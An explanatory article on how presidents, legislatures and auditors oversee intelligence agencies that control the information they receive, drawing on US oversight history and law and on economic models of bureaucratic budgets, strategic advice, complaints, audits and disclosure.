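# Overseeing agencies that control the information their overseers receive

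## Overseers, agencies and the ways information is controlled

Government oversight means checking what a public agency does and holding its officials to account. Presidents, ministers, legislatures, courts and auditors all do this, but they often rely on the agency to tell them what it has done. This problem is worst with intelligence services, which work in secret and which few outsiders can contradict. Company boards and regulators face a similar problem, including, recently, with firms that develop artificial intelligence.

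### Principals, agents and overseers

Suppose a president orders an intelligence service to arm a rebel group abroad. The service picks the middlemen, ships the rifles and reports that the rebels have them and now hold a border town. The local ambassador does not know about the operation, no reporter is near the town, and the rebels talk only to the service's officers. If a middleman sold the rifles to someone else, the president will find out only when the service reports it or something goes publicly wrong.

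Economists and political scientists call the president in this example the principal, the person on whose behalf someone else acts, and they call the service the agent. An overseer is anyone whose job is to check the agency. The president is therefore both principal and overseer, while a judge or an auditor can be an overseer without giving the service orders.

The service has an information monopoly, meaning that it is the president's only source on its own conduct. Most agencies have no such monopoly. If a farm ministry pays its subsidies late, farmers complain to their representatives and newspapers print the complaints. Oleszek (2004), in *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function*, lists secrecy, complexity and a lack of outside assistance as the constraints on overseeing intelligence. Even so, a monopoly can have gaps. The president might send a diplomat to count the rifles, which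 would make the service's report a verifiable disclosure, a statement that the overseer can check.

A covert action is an operation abroad in which a government intends to keep its own role hidden or unacknowledged, such as secretly arming rebels. The term does not cover spying to gather intelligence. A compartment is a classified programme open only to people on a named list. Even a general with the highest clearance is excluded if not on the list.

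### Who oversees an American intelligence agency

The president approves covert actions and follows them through the National Security Council, a committee of senior officials with its own White House staff. For both tasks, the president relies on the agency's proposal, its estimate of the risks and its progress reports. The secretaries of state and defense are somewhat better placed because embassies and military commands report to them separately, but they can compare accounts only if someone has told them that an operation exists. Justice Department lawyers advise on whether a programme is legal, generally by applying the law to the facts as the agency describes them. If that description is wrong, their opinion does not cover the programme the agency is actually running.

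One committee in each house of Congress specialises in intelligence. Several others, including the armed services, judiciary and appropriations committees, share jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. All of them depend on agencies for notifications, testimony and documents. Courts receive even less information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on national-security wiretaps, usually hears only the government's side, and its judges rely largely on officials' sworn statements.

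An inspector general is an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can read the agency's files directly, but they depend on the files being complete and on staff being willing to talk. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, is outside the agency and depends on it for access to its records. In the CIA's case, that access has long been disputed. *The Agency and the Hill*, Snider's history of the CIA's dealings with Congress, has separate entries on the question of such audits for 1959–62, 1984 and 1987–88.

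Agencies can stop sending information to any of these overseers. A Reuters report, syndicated as NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, cites two unnamed people who said lawmakers briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from the office of the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the US agencies. They said this happened after the American intervention in Iran in June 2025 and again after the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The director's team had accused lawmakers of leaking.

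### Five ways to control information

An agency can shape what its overseers know by any of the following means.

- Hiding that a programme exists. In 1959 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed congressional committees on Soviet strategic forces without telling them that the information came mainly from U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union. They learned of the flights a year later, when one was shot down, as Snider, in *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*, recounts.
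- Restricting who is told. The administration of George W. Bush first disclosed its warrantless surveillance programme to only four members of Congress, the senior members of the two intelligence committees, according to Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*.
- Selecting what is told. Senator J. William Fulbright gained entry to the CIA's closed briefings in 1966 and gave up after one or two, complaining that its officials "never reveal anything of significance".
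- Stating falsehoods. Congress learned in 1974 that the CIA had taken part in covert actions to overthrow President Salvador Allende of Chile, contrary, as Oleszek notes, to what the agency had said earlier.
- Delaying or destroying records. In 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered the destruction of files on MKUltra, the agency's programme of drug and behaviour-control experiments.

The ways an agency can control information differ in legality as well as method. Restricting a briefing to a few people can be lawful, while knowingly making a false statement to Congress can be a crime.

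Sometimes an overseer or the White House, rather than the agency, restricts information. Snider reports two examples. In the 1960s the CIA could brief other Senate committees only if Senator Richard Russell, who controlled its oversight in the Senate, approved. In 1970 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, objected to showing a House committee photographs of a Soviet submarine base in Cuba, but Helms, the CIA director, let the committee see them.

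### Deception, error and sincere belief

A report to an overseer can be wrong for quite different reasons. In the rifles example, an officer who knows that the middleman sold the rifles and still reports delivery is deceiving the president. An officer whose ledger confuses two shipments has made an error, and will presumably correct it when someone points it out. A third officer sees the rebels in the town and credits the rifles without ever asking whether the garrison had already left. That officer is sincere but may still be badly wrong about whether the programme worked.

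The president reads the same sentence whether an agency is lying or believes its own success stories, but the remedies differ. Prosecution may deter lying, but it does nothing about sincere mistakes. To catch those, the overseer needs someone outside the programme to judge the results. Telling the two cases apart usually takes internal papers from the time, which show what officials knew when they spoke, and the agency holds those papers too.

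Sometimes overseers can see that testimony conflicts with other evidence but can't tell why. In March 1969 the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, was arguing for money for a missile defence system. He testified that a new Soviet missile could give Moscow the ability to destroy all US land-based missiles within five years. Snider writes that this conflicted with the intelligence agencies' joint estimate from six months before. A senator who saw both could not tell from them whether Laird was misleading the Senate or honestly disagreed with the analysts.

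Delay raises the same doubt. On 21 May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint alleging that someone had limited the distribution of a classified report for political reasons. It reached congressional leaders eight months later, on 2 February 2026, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*. The complaint concerned the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, whose approval the inspector general needed before sharing it. Senator Mark Warner said it took six months of negotiation to obtain. The reason for the delay is disputed. Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026) reports that Gabbard's office blamed a legal review of the complaint's classified details and a government shutdown, and that an earlier inspector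 general had found that the allegation against her did not appear credible.

### What the law requires

For almost thirty years after the CIA's founding in 1947, congressional oversight relied on personal relationships. Small subcommittees of the armed services and appropriations committees oversaw the agency, with few staff and nowhere to store secret papers. By Snider's count, CIA records show eight briefings to the four parent committees in all of 1968, and often nobody kept a record of the proceedings. One writer whom Oleszek quotes said Dulles's accountability amounted to "an afternoon bourbon" with one chairman and "a breakfast chat" with another. Oleszek adds that recent scholarship suggests there may have been rather more oversight than such stories imply.

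Congress tightened its oversight of intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s. The Hughes–Ryan Amendment of 1974 barred spending on covert action unless the president issued a finding, a formal statement that the operation is important to national security. In 1975, press reports of domestic spying led both houses to open inquiries, under Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike. The abuses they uncovered persuaded Congress to create permanent committees, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976 and its House counterpart in 1977. President Jimmy Carter ordered agencies in 1978 to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", and Congress put the phrase into law in its intelligence authorization act for 1981, as the Congressional Research Service describes.

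The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* now require the president to keep the congressional committees informed, including about significant activities that an agency is still planning. The president must also report illegal activities promptly. The committees have no veto, so an operation can begin without their approval. The head of an agency must notify Congress before setting up a new compartment or spending money on it.

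The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets stricter rules for covert action. The president must approve it in a written finding, or in an emergency put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise something that has already happened. Normally both committees receive it before the action starts.

In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" the president may instead limit notice to eight leaders, known as the Gang of Eight. They are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must then give written reasons, tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists, and describe its subject in general terms. Within 180 days the president must give them access to the finding or explain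 again why access should stay limited. The president may also give Congress no advance notice, but must later explain the omission and inform the committees "in a timely fashion", a period the statute does not define in days.

The House committee voted in 2009 to replace the eight-leader rule, and the administration warned of a veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. Congress kept the rule and in 2010 added the 180-day review and the general description for other members.

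The rule covers only covert action, so whether it applies depends largely on how an administration classifies a programme. The four-member briefings on warrantless surveillance had no basis in statute. Before his confirmation as director of national intelligence in 2009, Dennis Blair told the Senate committee that neither the surveillance programme nor the CIA's detention and interrogation programme was a covert action. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this meant that briefings on the two programmes should not have been limited to the eight leaders.

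The wording also leaves room for argument over what officials may withhold. An official who wants to hold something back can cite the provision that agency heads must keep the committees informed of covert actions only so far as this is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. A committee can answer that, under the general oversight provisions, nothing in the law authorises officials to withhold information from it on the grounds that sharing it would be unauthorised disclosure.

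A notification rule also does little for a committee that does not know a notification is missing. In 1986 the leaders of the Senate committee and the CIA's director, William Casey, agreed that the committee would receive advance notice when significant military equipment was to be sent to an ongoing operation for the first time. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), they reportedly agreed to this several months after President Ronald Reagan had signed a finding that authorised the secret transfer of missiles to Iran. Congress did not yet know about the finding.

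Parliamentary systems tend to give the legislature less information. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose present powers come from the Justice and Security Act 2013, draws its members from both houses of Parliament, but the prime minister must first nominate them. The committee does not normally examine ongoing operations, and ministers may refuse it sensitive information on national-security grounds. The government generally has no duty to tell the committee about an operation before it begins, whereas a US president who does not inform the intelligence committees of a covert action must by statute explain why to them.

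### Three views of whether oversight works

Some observers conclude that an agency's monopoly on information defeats oversight. They argue that an overseer who learns only what the agency chooses to supply cannot tell a good programme from a bad one, and that more committees or stricter notification rules will not help while the agency still writes the reports.

Others think this view overstates the importance of observing agencies directly. Overseers control budgets, appointments and the law, and they can hear from rivals, complainants and reporters when something goes wrong. An agency that expects to be punished for a scandal may behave reasonably well even when nobody is watching.

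More sceptical observers doubt that overseers want the information. A president or senator who knows about a secret programme shares the blame if it fails, but one who was never told can truthfully say so. If this view is right, a study of the history should look for questions that overseers could have asked but did not.

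## The view that the agency's control of information defeats oversight

The pessimistic view of oversight is at least a century old. In *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society*, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that the political master of a trained civil service is always a "dilettante", whether that master is a king, a president, a parliament or the voters, and that officials widen the gap in expertise by keeping what they know secret. Economists later built formal models of the same problem, which show more exactly when an information monopoly gives an agency power.

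### Weber on official secrecy

Weber had watched the parliament of imperial Germany, the Reichstag, try to supervise ministries without the power to demand their papers. In *Parliament and Government in Germany* (1918), he traced officials' power to two kinds of knowledge. One is technical training, which a parliament can partly match by having its own experts question officials. The other is what he called official information, the concrete facts of a case, which reach officials only through their office's files and staff. A member of parliament who understands artillery, for example, may not know how many shells the army has.

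Officials protect this advantage by declaring the facts secret. Weber accepted that diplomacy and military planning need some secrecy, but he thought officials defended it far beyond those fields, and that this wider secrecy was "merely a device to protect the administration from control". He wrote that a bureaucracy naturally prefers a badly informed and therefore powerless parliament, but only so far as parliament's ignorance suits the bureaucracy's own interests. An agency that wants money or legal cover has some reason to explain itself.

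Weber's example of a powerless master is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose officials ignored his decrees to abolish serfdom. Weber thought an absolute monarch was in one sense weaker than a constitutional one, because he depended on his officials for everything he knew, while a constitutional king also heard public criticism of them. A president running a secret programme is in much the same position as Frederick, because he has the highest authority over the programme but almost no one outside it can tell him how it is going.

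Weber thought oversight was still possible. He wanted parliament to have a right of enquiry, with access to files, on-the-spot inspections and sworn testimony. He also wanted a minority of members, perhaps a hundred, to be able to demand an enquiry, so that a majority could not protect its own ministers. He expected parliament to use the power rarely, because the threat of an enquiry would make officials account properly for their actions. Germany later adopted the idea. According to *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities*, both the Weimar constitution and the one that followed the Second World War included a parliamentary right to take evidence.

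So Weber's argument that oversight fails applies only when the overseer cannot get the facts without the official's good will. People who apply the argument to intelligence agencies believe this is normal there. *Weber* (2009), a commentary in Harper's, applied the argument to Washington, arguing that claims of secrecy more often hide foolish, corrupt or criminal conduct than protect the country. The commentary gives no count of secrets to support "more often", and it is hard to see how an outsider could compile one.

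### Niskanen's budget model

The American economist William Niskanen gave the pessimistic view a mathematical form in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He was writing about the size of government, and his model covers agencies of any kind, not just secret ones. Miller and Moe (1983) set out the model before criticising it in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*. In the model, the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget. Only the agency knows what its work costs, and it also knows how much the legislature would pay. It offers one package of services at one total price, which the legislature must accept or get nothing.

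Suppose the agency runs border patrols. The legislature values Q patrols at aQ − bQ², so each extra patrol is worth less than the one before. The patrols cost cQ + dQ², so each extra one costs more than the one before. This example uses the invented figures a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1.

A legislature that knew the costs would buy patrols until the next one would cost as much as it was worth. That happens at Q = (a − c)/(2(b + d)), or 20 patrols. They cost 800 and are worth 1,600, a net gain of 800.

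The agency offers 40 patrols for 2,400 instead. Forty patrols are worth 2,400 to the legislature, so it gains nothing from the deal, but a tiny discount is enough to win its vote. The legislature doesn't know that 20 patrols would have cost only 800. The agency ends up with three times the budget and twice the output that an informed legislature would have chosen.

An auditor looking for waste would find none here. Forty patrols really do cost 2,400, and the agency carries out every one of them as cheaply as possible. The problem is that half of them should not exist. (If costs were much lower, the agency would reach the largest budget the legislature would ever grant with money left over, and could spend the surplus on things like unnecessary staff.)

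Miller and Moe object that Niskanen's legislature is oddly passive, because it tells the agency the most it would pay for each level of service and then lets the agency choose. Real committees set many of the terms on which they deal with agencies. Miller and Moe therefore model a committee that shares the views of the whole legislature and pays a flat price per unit. In their model, the outcome depends largely on which side must state its position first.

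If the committee first reveals how many patrols it would buy at each price, the agency can name the price that suits it best. With the figures above, the agency claims that a patrol costs 50. The committee buys 25 for 1,250 and keeps a gain of 625.

The committee does better by hiding its demand and making the agency state how many patrols it would supply at every possible price. An agency that wants the largest budget but does not know which price the committee will pick does best by offering as many patrols as each price will cover. Those offers reveal its true costs, so the committee can choose 20 patrols for 800, which is what a fully informed legislature would have bought.

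| Arrangement | Patrols | Budget | Legislature's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature knows the costs | 20 | 800 | 800 |
| Agency makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer (Niskanen) | 40 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Committee reveals its demand first | 25 | 1,250 | 625 |
| Committee hides its demand | 20 | 800 | 800 |

The agency has an information monopoly in all three of the lower rows, which differ in how much it knows about its overseer and how freely it can frame the choice. Miller and Moe conclude from this that budget reforms requiring politicians to spell out their goals in advance may backfire, because agencies then learn how much they can ask for.

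This objection has limits, some of which Miller and Moe acknowledge. They call the conditions for the best result unrealistic, though no more so than those of textbook competition. A committee member who wants more patrols can leak the committee's limit to the agency, and an agency that has dealt with the same committee for twenty years can probably guess it anyway. The flat price also matters, because if the committee reveals its demand and drops the flat price, the agency can again tailor its cost claims to take the whole gain. Flat prices work for patrols or aircraft, but not for operations that have no sensible unit price, such as overthrowing a government.

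Niskanen's result also holds in full when the committee's members want the service far more than their colleagues do, provided that the deciding votes belong to members typical of the whole legislature. Hiding the committee's demand then makes no difference. Miller and Moe say that in this case the legislature is partly at fault for letting enthusiasts supervise the agency they favour.

The evidence for Niskanen's prediction is thin. In *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, Conybeare (1984) points out that the prediction requires the agency to extract the full value of every unit it supplies, and that an agency with less bargaining power may produce less than a private industry would. An agency seeking the largest budget would stop expanding once further output began to reduce its total budget. Conybeare also cites a survey of spending studies, three of which reported 19 estimates that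 bear on this. Only 6 fitted the prediction, and the rest generally implied that agencies had expanded past that point.

Most of those studies, however, covered local governments, where the people paying for a service may know more about it and have more say over it, so the studies provide little evidence about a secret national agency. The model's lasting contribution is its account of how an agency could exploit a cost that only it knows, and that account depends on the legislature having no better way to bargain.

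### How much can a biased adviser tell an overseer?

Intelligence agencies provide advice as well as services. A president may ask how serious a threat is, or how large an operation should be, and have no way to check the answer. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message affects them only through that action, and the receiver cannot verify it.

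Suppose the intelligence service in the rifles example knows how large an arms programme the situation calls for, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the largest possible). The president knows only that every point on the scale is equally likely. The president wants the programme to match the true figure, while the service always wants it 0.1 larger. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the gap between the programme they get and the one they want, so a large mistake is much worse than several small ones.

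The service cannot report the exact figure and have the president believe it. If the president took its figures at face value, a service that knew the right answer was 0.5 would say 0.6. A president who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the service would then say 0.7. The service would exaggerate more after each correction, so the president could learn nothing from its precise figures.

The president can sometimes trust vaguer messages. Suppose the service may say only "low" or "high", and both sides first understand "low" to mean below 0.5. The president would respond with a programme at the middle of the range, 0.25 for "low" and 0.75 for "high". If the true figure is 0.45, the service wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it says "high". The president therefore can't trust messages with a cutoff of 0.5 either.

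The dividing line has to move down to 0.3, where the service no longer gains by misreporting which side of the line the true figure is on. The president now responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. When the true figure is exactly 0.3, the service wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two responses, so it does not care which message it sends. It prefers the smaller programme when the figure is below 0.3 and the larger one when it is above, so it reports honestly in both cases.

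A third credible message is impossible at this level of disagreement. For the service to be honest at every dividing line, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fit on the scale. With three ranges, the upper two would have to be at least 0.4 and 0.8 long, which together exceed the whole scale.

The president's expected loss is then about 0.031. With no advice, the president would choose 0.5 every time and expect to lose about 0.083, so the two crude messages remove a little over 60 percent of that loss. "Low" is fairly informative, but "high" covers seven-tenths of the scale, and a service that wants larger programmes will send it more often.

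Even this much communication is not guaranteed. If the president ignores every report, the service has no reason to choose its words carefully, and its careless reports then justify ignoring them. At a bias of 0.25 or more, this cycle is the only possible outcome, because the dividing line reaches the bottom of the scale and the service would say "high" whatever it knew. At a bias of 0.01, up to seven messages are credible.

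If the bias were zero, the service could report the exact figure and the president could believe it, even with no independent information and the service's files as secret as before. In this model, information is lost only when the service has secrets and its aims differ from the president's. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) note that the expert has an incentive to use her information strategically, and that the decision maker has an incentive to read her advice in light of her bias.

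Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original paper's proof that such outcomes exist, but they confirmed the theorem and supplied a corrected proof in their *Corrigendum*.

The service also loses from the arrangement. If it could prove what it knew, the president would always choose the true figure, and the service's loss would be 0.01, the square of 0.1. With two credible messages, its expected loss is about 0.041. An agency that complains that its overseers don't believe it may be right, and may also have caused their disbelief.

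| Arrangement, with a bias of 0.1 | President's expected loss | Service's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| President learns the exact figure | 0 | 0.010 |
| Service makes the decision itself | 0.010 | 0 |
| Service gives one of two credible messages | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| President receives no advice | 0.083 | 0.093 |

On the numbers in the second row, a president who cannot check the service's advice would do better to let the service decide, which is awkward for anyone who believes in oversight. The programme would always be 0.1 too large, but that is a smaller mistake than the president would typically make by choosing from vague reports. The calculation assumes that the service's bias would stay at 0.1 without supervision, which a sensible president might doubt. Still, it suggests how an overseer could reasonably end up approving whatever an agency proposes.

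### Glennon's "double government"

Michael Glennon, an American law professor, argues that something like this has happened to US national security policy as a whole. In *National Security and Double Government* (2014), he borrows the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot's distinction between the British institutions that impress the public and those that actually govern. Glennon places Congress, the courts and to a large extent the presidency in the first group. He thinks a network of several hundred officials who run the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law-enforcement agencies makes most of the important decisions. He attributes this to the officials' expertise and secrets, and to the strong reasons elected politicians have to defer to them, and does not claim that the officials conspire.

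He mainly wants to explain why Barack Obama kept so many of George W. Bush's security policies as president after criticising them as a candidate. If officials largely set the policy, a new president would change little of it.

Glennon's explanation fits those facts, but so do others. A new president may read the secret files and honestly change his mind. Or he may fear being blamed for an attack if he relaxes the policy, whatever the agencies tell him. Continuity alone therefore doesn't show that control of information was responsible. Showing that would require cases in which a president or a committee would have chosen differently if they had known facts that the agencies did not share.

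Still, the pessimistic view is strongest on national security. A secret programme may have no outside witnesses, and members of Congress who learn of it often cannot discuss it with colleagues or outside experts.

### What the view leaves out

All these arguments treat information as the source of an agency's power. Moe (2006), in *Political Control and the Power of the Agent*, argues that public employees also have power because they can organise to influence elections, and so help choose the politicians who oversee them. His evidence comes from American schoolteachers, whose unions he finds active and influential in selecting the officials who are supposed to govern them.

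An intelligence service cannot campaign the way a teachers' union can, so his findings may not apply directly. It might have political influence by other routes, such as sympathetic former officials or contractors with plants in important districts. If it does, giving a committee perfect information would not be enough to restore control, since members might know the facts and still be unwilling to act on them. For the same reason, a committee's letting an agency have its way does not show that the agency withheld information from it, though people often infer this.

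The models also leave out other informants. In Crawford and Sobel's example, the president has only one source. An ambassador who knew the right figure and shared the president's aims could report it, and the president's loss would fall to zero whatever the service said. A second intelligence service might help less, because if it also wanted larger programmes, it too would be tempted to exaggerate.

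Weber describes this remedy in *Bureaucracy*. Rulers gathered their experts into standing councils and had them argue in front of one another, so that the experts kept each other in check. Governments gave up these councils when they came to value quick, unified decisions over thorough preparation. A compartment takes away much of the same protection because it can exclude the officials who would have known enough to disagree.

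The example also assumes that the president and the service meet only once, so the service faces no consequences for a misleading report. In practice they meet repeatedly, and a president who later learns the truth can discount the service's next report or dismiss its director. Weber noted that kings had a similar advantage, because ambitious officials were always waiting to replace an inconvenient one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper on a related problem, distinguishes unverifiable advice from verifiable disclosure, then considers advisers who can lie but face a penalty for it.

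The model also overstates how well overseers can do, because it assumes that the president knows exactly how biased the service is and that the service knows the truth. A real president has to guess at the bias, and may discount an honest warning or accept an inflated one. The service may also be sincerely wrong, in which case removing its bias would not correct its report.

Repeated dealings help more when the truth comes out in time to matter. If the rebels publicly lose the town, the president can compare the loss with what the service promised. If the operation stays secret, the service may still be the only source on whether its last report was right, and the officials who wrote it may have retired by the time anyone else finds out.

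## The view that overseers can control what they cannot see

Many political scientists think the pessimistic view exaggerates how much an overseer has to see. The people an agency harms can report it, and a heavy enough penalty can deter misconduct that an overseer would probably miss.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) made the best-known version of this argument in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, answering critics who said that Congress neglected its duty to supervise the executive branch. In what they called police-patrol oversight, a committee inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, and investigates when they do. They argued that Congress had rationally preferred fire alarms to police patrols.

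Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 50 of them wrong. A committee with enough staff to read 200 files will find one error on average. If most of the 50 wronged applicants write to their representatives, Congress will hear about far more of the errors, and the applicants will have done most of the work of finding them. Complaints also help when a law is vague. A committee may be unable to say whether a fee is "reasonable" until somebody who pays it objects.

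Politicians have another motive for preferring alarms. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, assume that members of Congress mainly want re-election, and observe that members of the intelligence committees get public attention only for correcting failures the public has heard about. A member who reads 200 files and finds nothing wrong therefore has little to tell voters.

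Alarms can also restrain an agency without being set off. Cameron and Gordon explain in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (2021) that an agency that expects complaints may avoid the conduct that would provoke them, in which case there would be few complaints and few hearings. Zegart writes in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011) that some intelligence officials speak of "the threat of the green felt table", meaning the prospect of a congressional hearing. She accepts that this threat can be powerful, but adds that "from the outside, it looks like no oversight at all".

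A committee may hold few hearings because the agencies it oversees are behaving well or because it is neglecting its job. Zegart counted 23 hearings by the House intelligence committee in 2005, including secret ones, compared with 104 by the House committee on foreign affairs. We cannot tell from these counts which explanation is right. Zegart believes that oversight was weak, partly because nearly all of the more than eighty officials, legislators and staff she interviewed thought it was bad and getting worse.

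Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* concludes that, for government as a whole, congressional oversight significantly affects what agencies do. Congress also does a lot of routine oversight without a complaint prompting it, so its preference for alarms may be weaker than McCubbins and Schwartz supposed.

### When can an overseer believe a complaint?

People who complain about an agency usually want something. A company that has lost a contract, for example, may allege favouritism whether or not there was any. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) therefore asked when a legislature can learn enough from others to control officials who know more than it does.

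Lupia and McCubbins describe the model in a companion article, *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994). An agency proposes a new policy, and the legislature must accept it or keep the existing one. An informed outsider, who may be lying, tells the legislature that the proposal is better or worse than the existing policy. With some probability, a third party then reveals the truth, and an outsider who lied is penalized. The legislature can also spend resources to investigate for itself.

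Four things can make the outsider's message informative:

- The outsider probably wants the same result as the legislature.
- Lying carries a penalty.
- Someone may check the message.
- An informed person has done something costly, which shows how much is at stake. Someone who spends $100 promoting a proposal presumably expects to gain at least $100 from it.

If all four are missing, the legislature learns nothing from the outsider. If investigating is also too expensive, the legislature effectively gives up control of any decision it delegates to the agency.

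A penalty can be useful even when it does not stop every lie. In *Who Controls?*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) give an example in which an adviser receives $11 if the legislature rejects a proposal, $19 if it accepts plan X and $24 if it accepts plan Y. The legislature does not know which plan it is considering. Lying costs the adviser $10.

The adviser would gain $8 by falsely recommending a bad version of X, which is less than the $10 penalty for lying. Falsely recommending a bad version of Y would gain the adviser $13, which is more than the penalty. A legislature that hears a recommendation can therefore rule out a bad X, but it can't be sure that the plan is good. If only half of all lies were detected, the expected penalty would drop to $5, and the legislature could no longer rule out a bad X.

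The legislature can make checking more likely by listening to groups that oppose each other. For example, an airline and a pilots' union that disagree about a safety rule each have a reason to expose the other's false claims. Lupia and McCubbins expect this to work best on issues that matter to many well-informed groups.

People who could complain can also mislead an overseer by staying quiet. Cameron and Gordon compare the clients of a public agency to students, who complain about grades that are too low but not about grades that are too high. An agency that gives people benefits they do not deserve may therefore draw no complaints. Similarly, a middleman whom an intelligence service overpays for rifles has no reason to tell Congress. Other people complain too much. Cameron and Gordon describe research on appeal courts, in which a judge who dissents over every small departure from the Supreme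 Court's views risks having the Court ignore the dissents.

### Deterrence by audit

An overseer that receives no complaints can still inspect some of an agency's work and punish any misconduct it finds. Suppose misconduct is worth 2 to an agency, the penalty is 10 and the chance of discovery is 0.3. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 10, or 3, which is more than the agency would gain. An agency that weighs the two will therefore avoid misconduct, even though the overseer would miss seven violations out of ten.

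If the agency can keep half the evidence from the auditor, the chance of discovery falls to 0.15. The expected penalty is then 1.5, which is less than the gain from misconduct. The auditor may not notice a difference, because the inspections continue and the files still arrive.

This calculation assumes that the chance of discovery falls in proportion to the evidence hidden. If the evidence consists of many separate documents, any of which would expose the misconduct, hiding half of them lowers the chance slightly less, to about 0.16, which is still too low to deter misconduct.

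The overseer could raise the penalty to 15, which brings the expected penalty back up to 2.25. A second source would also help. If a rival agency has an independent one-in-ten chance of exposing the misconduct, the combined chance of discovery is 1 − (0.85 × 0.9), or 0.235.

| Arrangement | Chance of punishment | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does misconduct worth 2 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor sees all the evidence | 0.30 | 10 | 3.00 | No |
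| Agency hides half the evidence | 0.15 | 10 | 1.50 | Yes |
| Agency hides half, higher penalty | 0.15 | 15 | 2.25 | No |
| Agency hides half, rival may expose it | 0.235 | 10 | 2.35 | No |
| Auditor sees everything, overseer punishes half of what it finds | 0.15 | 10 | 1.50 | Yes |

The last row reflects Lupia and McCubbins's point about penalties for lying. Deterrence depends on the chance of catching an offender, the chance of punishing one who is caught, and the size of the punishment. A lenient overseer can therefore undo deterrence as thoroughly as a secretive agency can. Lupia and McCubbins think catching offenders is likely to be the hardest of the three to arrange.

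Raising the penalty has limits. A president who depends on an intelligence service can't credibly threaten to close it over a missing shipment. A heavier penalty also does nothing about sincere mistakes.

### Verifiable disclosure

So far the overseer has had to find evidence or get it from someone else, but sometimes the agency will volunteer it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) and a paper on warranties by the economist Sanford Grossman from the same year study sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. A sensible buyer assumes that anything the seller keeps back is unfavourable, which gives the seller a reason to show everything.

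Suppose the service that is arming rebels has signed receipts showing what share of the rifles reached them. It can show the receipts or say nothing, but it can't forge them. It wants to look as successful as possible. The president thinks every share from none to all is equally likely.

Suppose the president at first takes silence to mean an average result, 50 percent. Any service that had delivered more than 50 percent would then produce its receipts. Once the president realises this, silence implies a result below 50 percent, or 25 percent on average. A service that had delivered 30 or 40 percent would then do better to produce its receipts too. The same reasoning lowers the average to 12.5 percent and then further, until the president takes silence to mean that no rifles arrived.

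The result differs sharply from Crawford and Sobel's, in which an adviser with different aims could send only vague messages. The results differ because the president can check a receipt. The service still wants to look better than it is, and nobody has threatened it with a penalty.

In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed why this reasoning fails when the audience can't tell whether the evidence exists. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the middleman never signed any receipts. A silent service might then be hiding a bad result, or it might have no receipts to show. The president can't assume the worst, because the service may have done well.

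With these figures, the service shows its receipts if it delivered more than a third of the rifles and otherwise says nothing. One quarter of the time it has no receipts, and the true share averages 50 percent. Another quarter of the time it has receipts for less than a third and hides them, and the true share averages about 17 percent. The two cases average 33 percent, so the president assumes that a silent service delivered a third, and a service that delivered less gains by staying silent.

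A service therefore gets credit for a third of the rifles whether it delivered none of them or delivered them all but never obtained receipts. Even if the chance that receipts never existed is only 4 percent, the service can still hide any result below about 17 percent.

Record-keeping rules matter partly for this reason. An agency that does its business by word of mouth, or destroys its files as the CIA did with MKUltra, can use the lack of records as an excuse. That is harder when the agency must keep receipts and faces a penalty if they are missing.

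The overseer also has to know what to ask. Grossman and Simon report that Mike DeWine, a former senator, said of intelligence officials that "they answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions". A committee that has never heard of a programme can't draw conclusions from an agency's silence about it. The worst case isn't always obvious either, because a service may want its operations to look successful when it is defending its record but the enemy to look strong when it is asking for money.

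### Rival agencies as second sources

Where several agencies do similar work, each may know enough to contradict the others. In *The CIA and Congress*, a history reviewed by Snider (2006), David Barrett found that the FBI objected to the CIA's creation and that military intelligence worked behind the scenes against the legislation. Both had a motive to tell Congress about the new agency's weaknesses.

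The military dropped its opposition when legislators assured it that it would keep its own intelligence services. This should probably worry overseers who want rival agencies to report on one another, because once two agencies have settled who does what, each may prefer that nobody looks closely at either.

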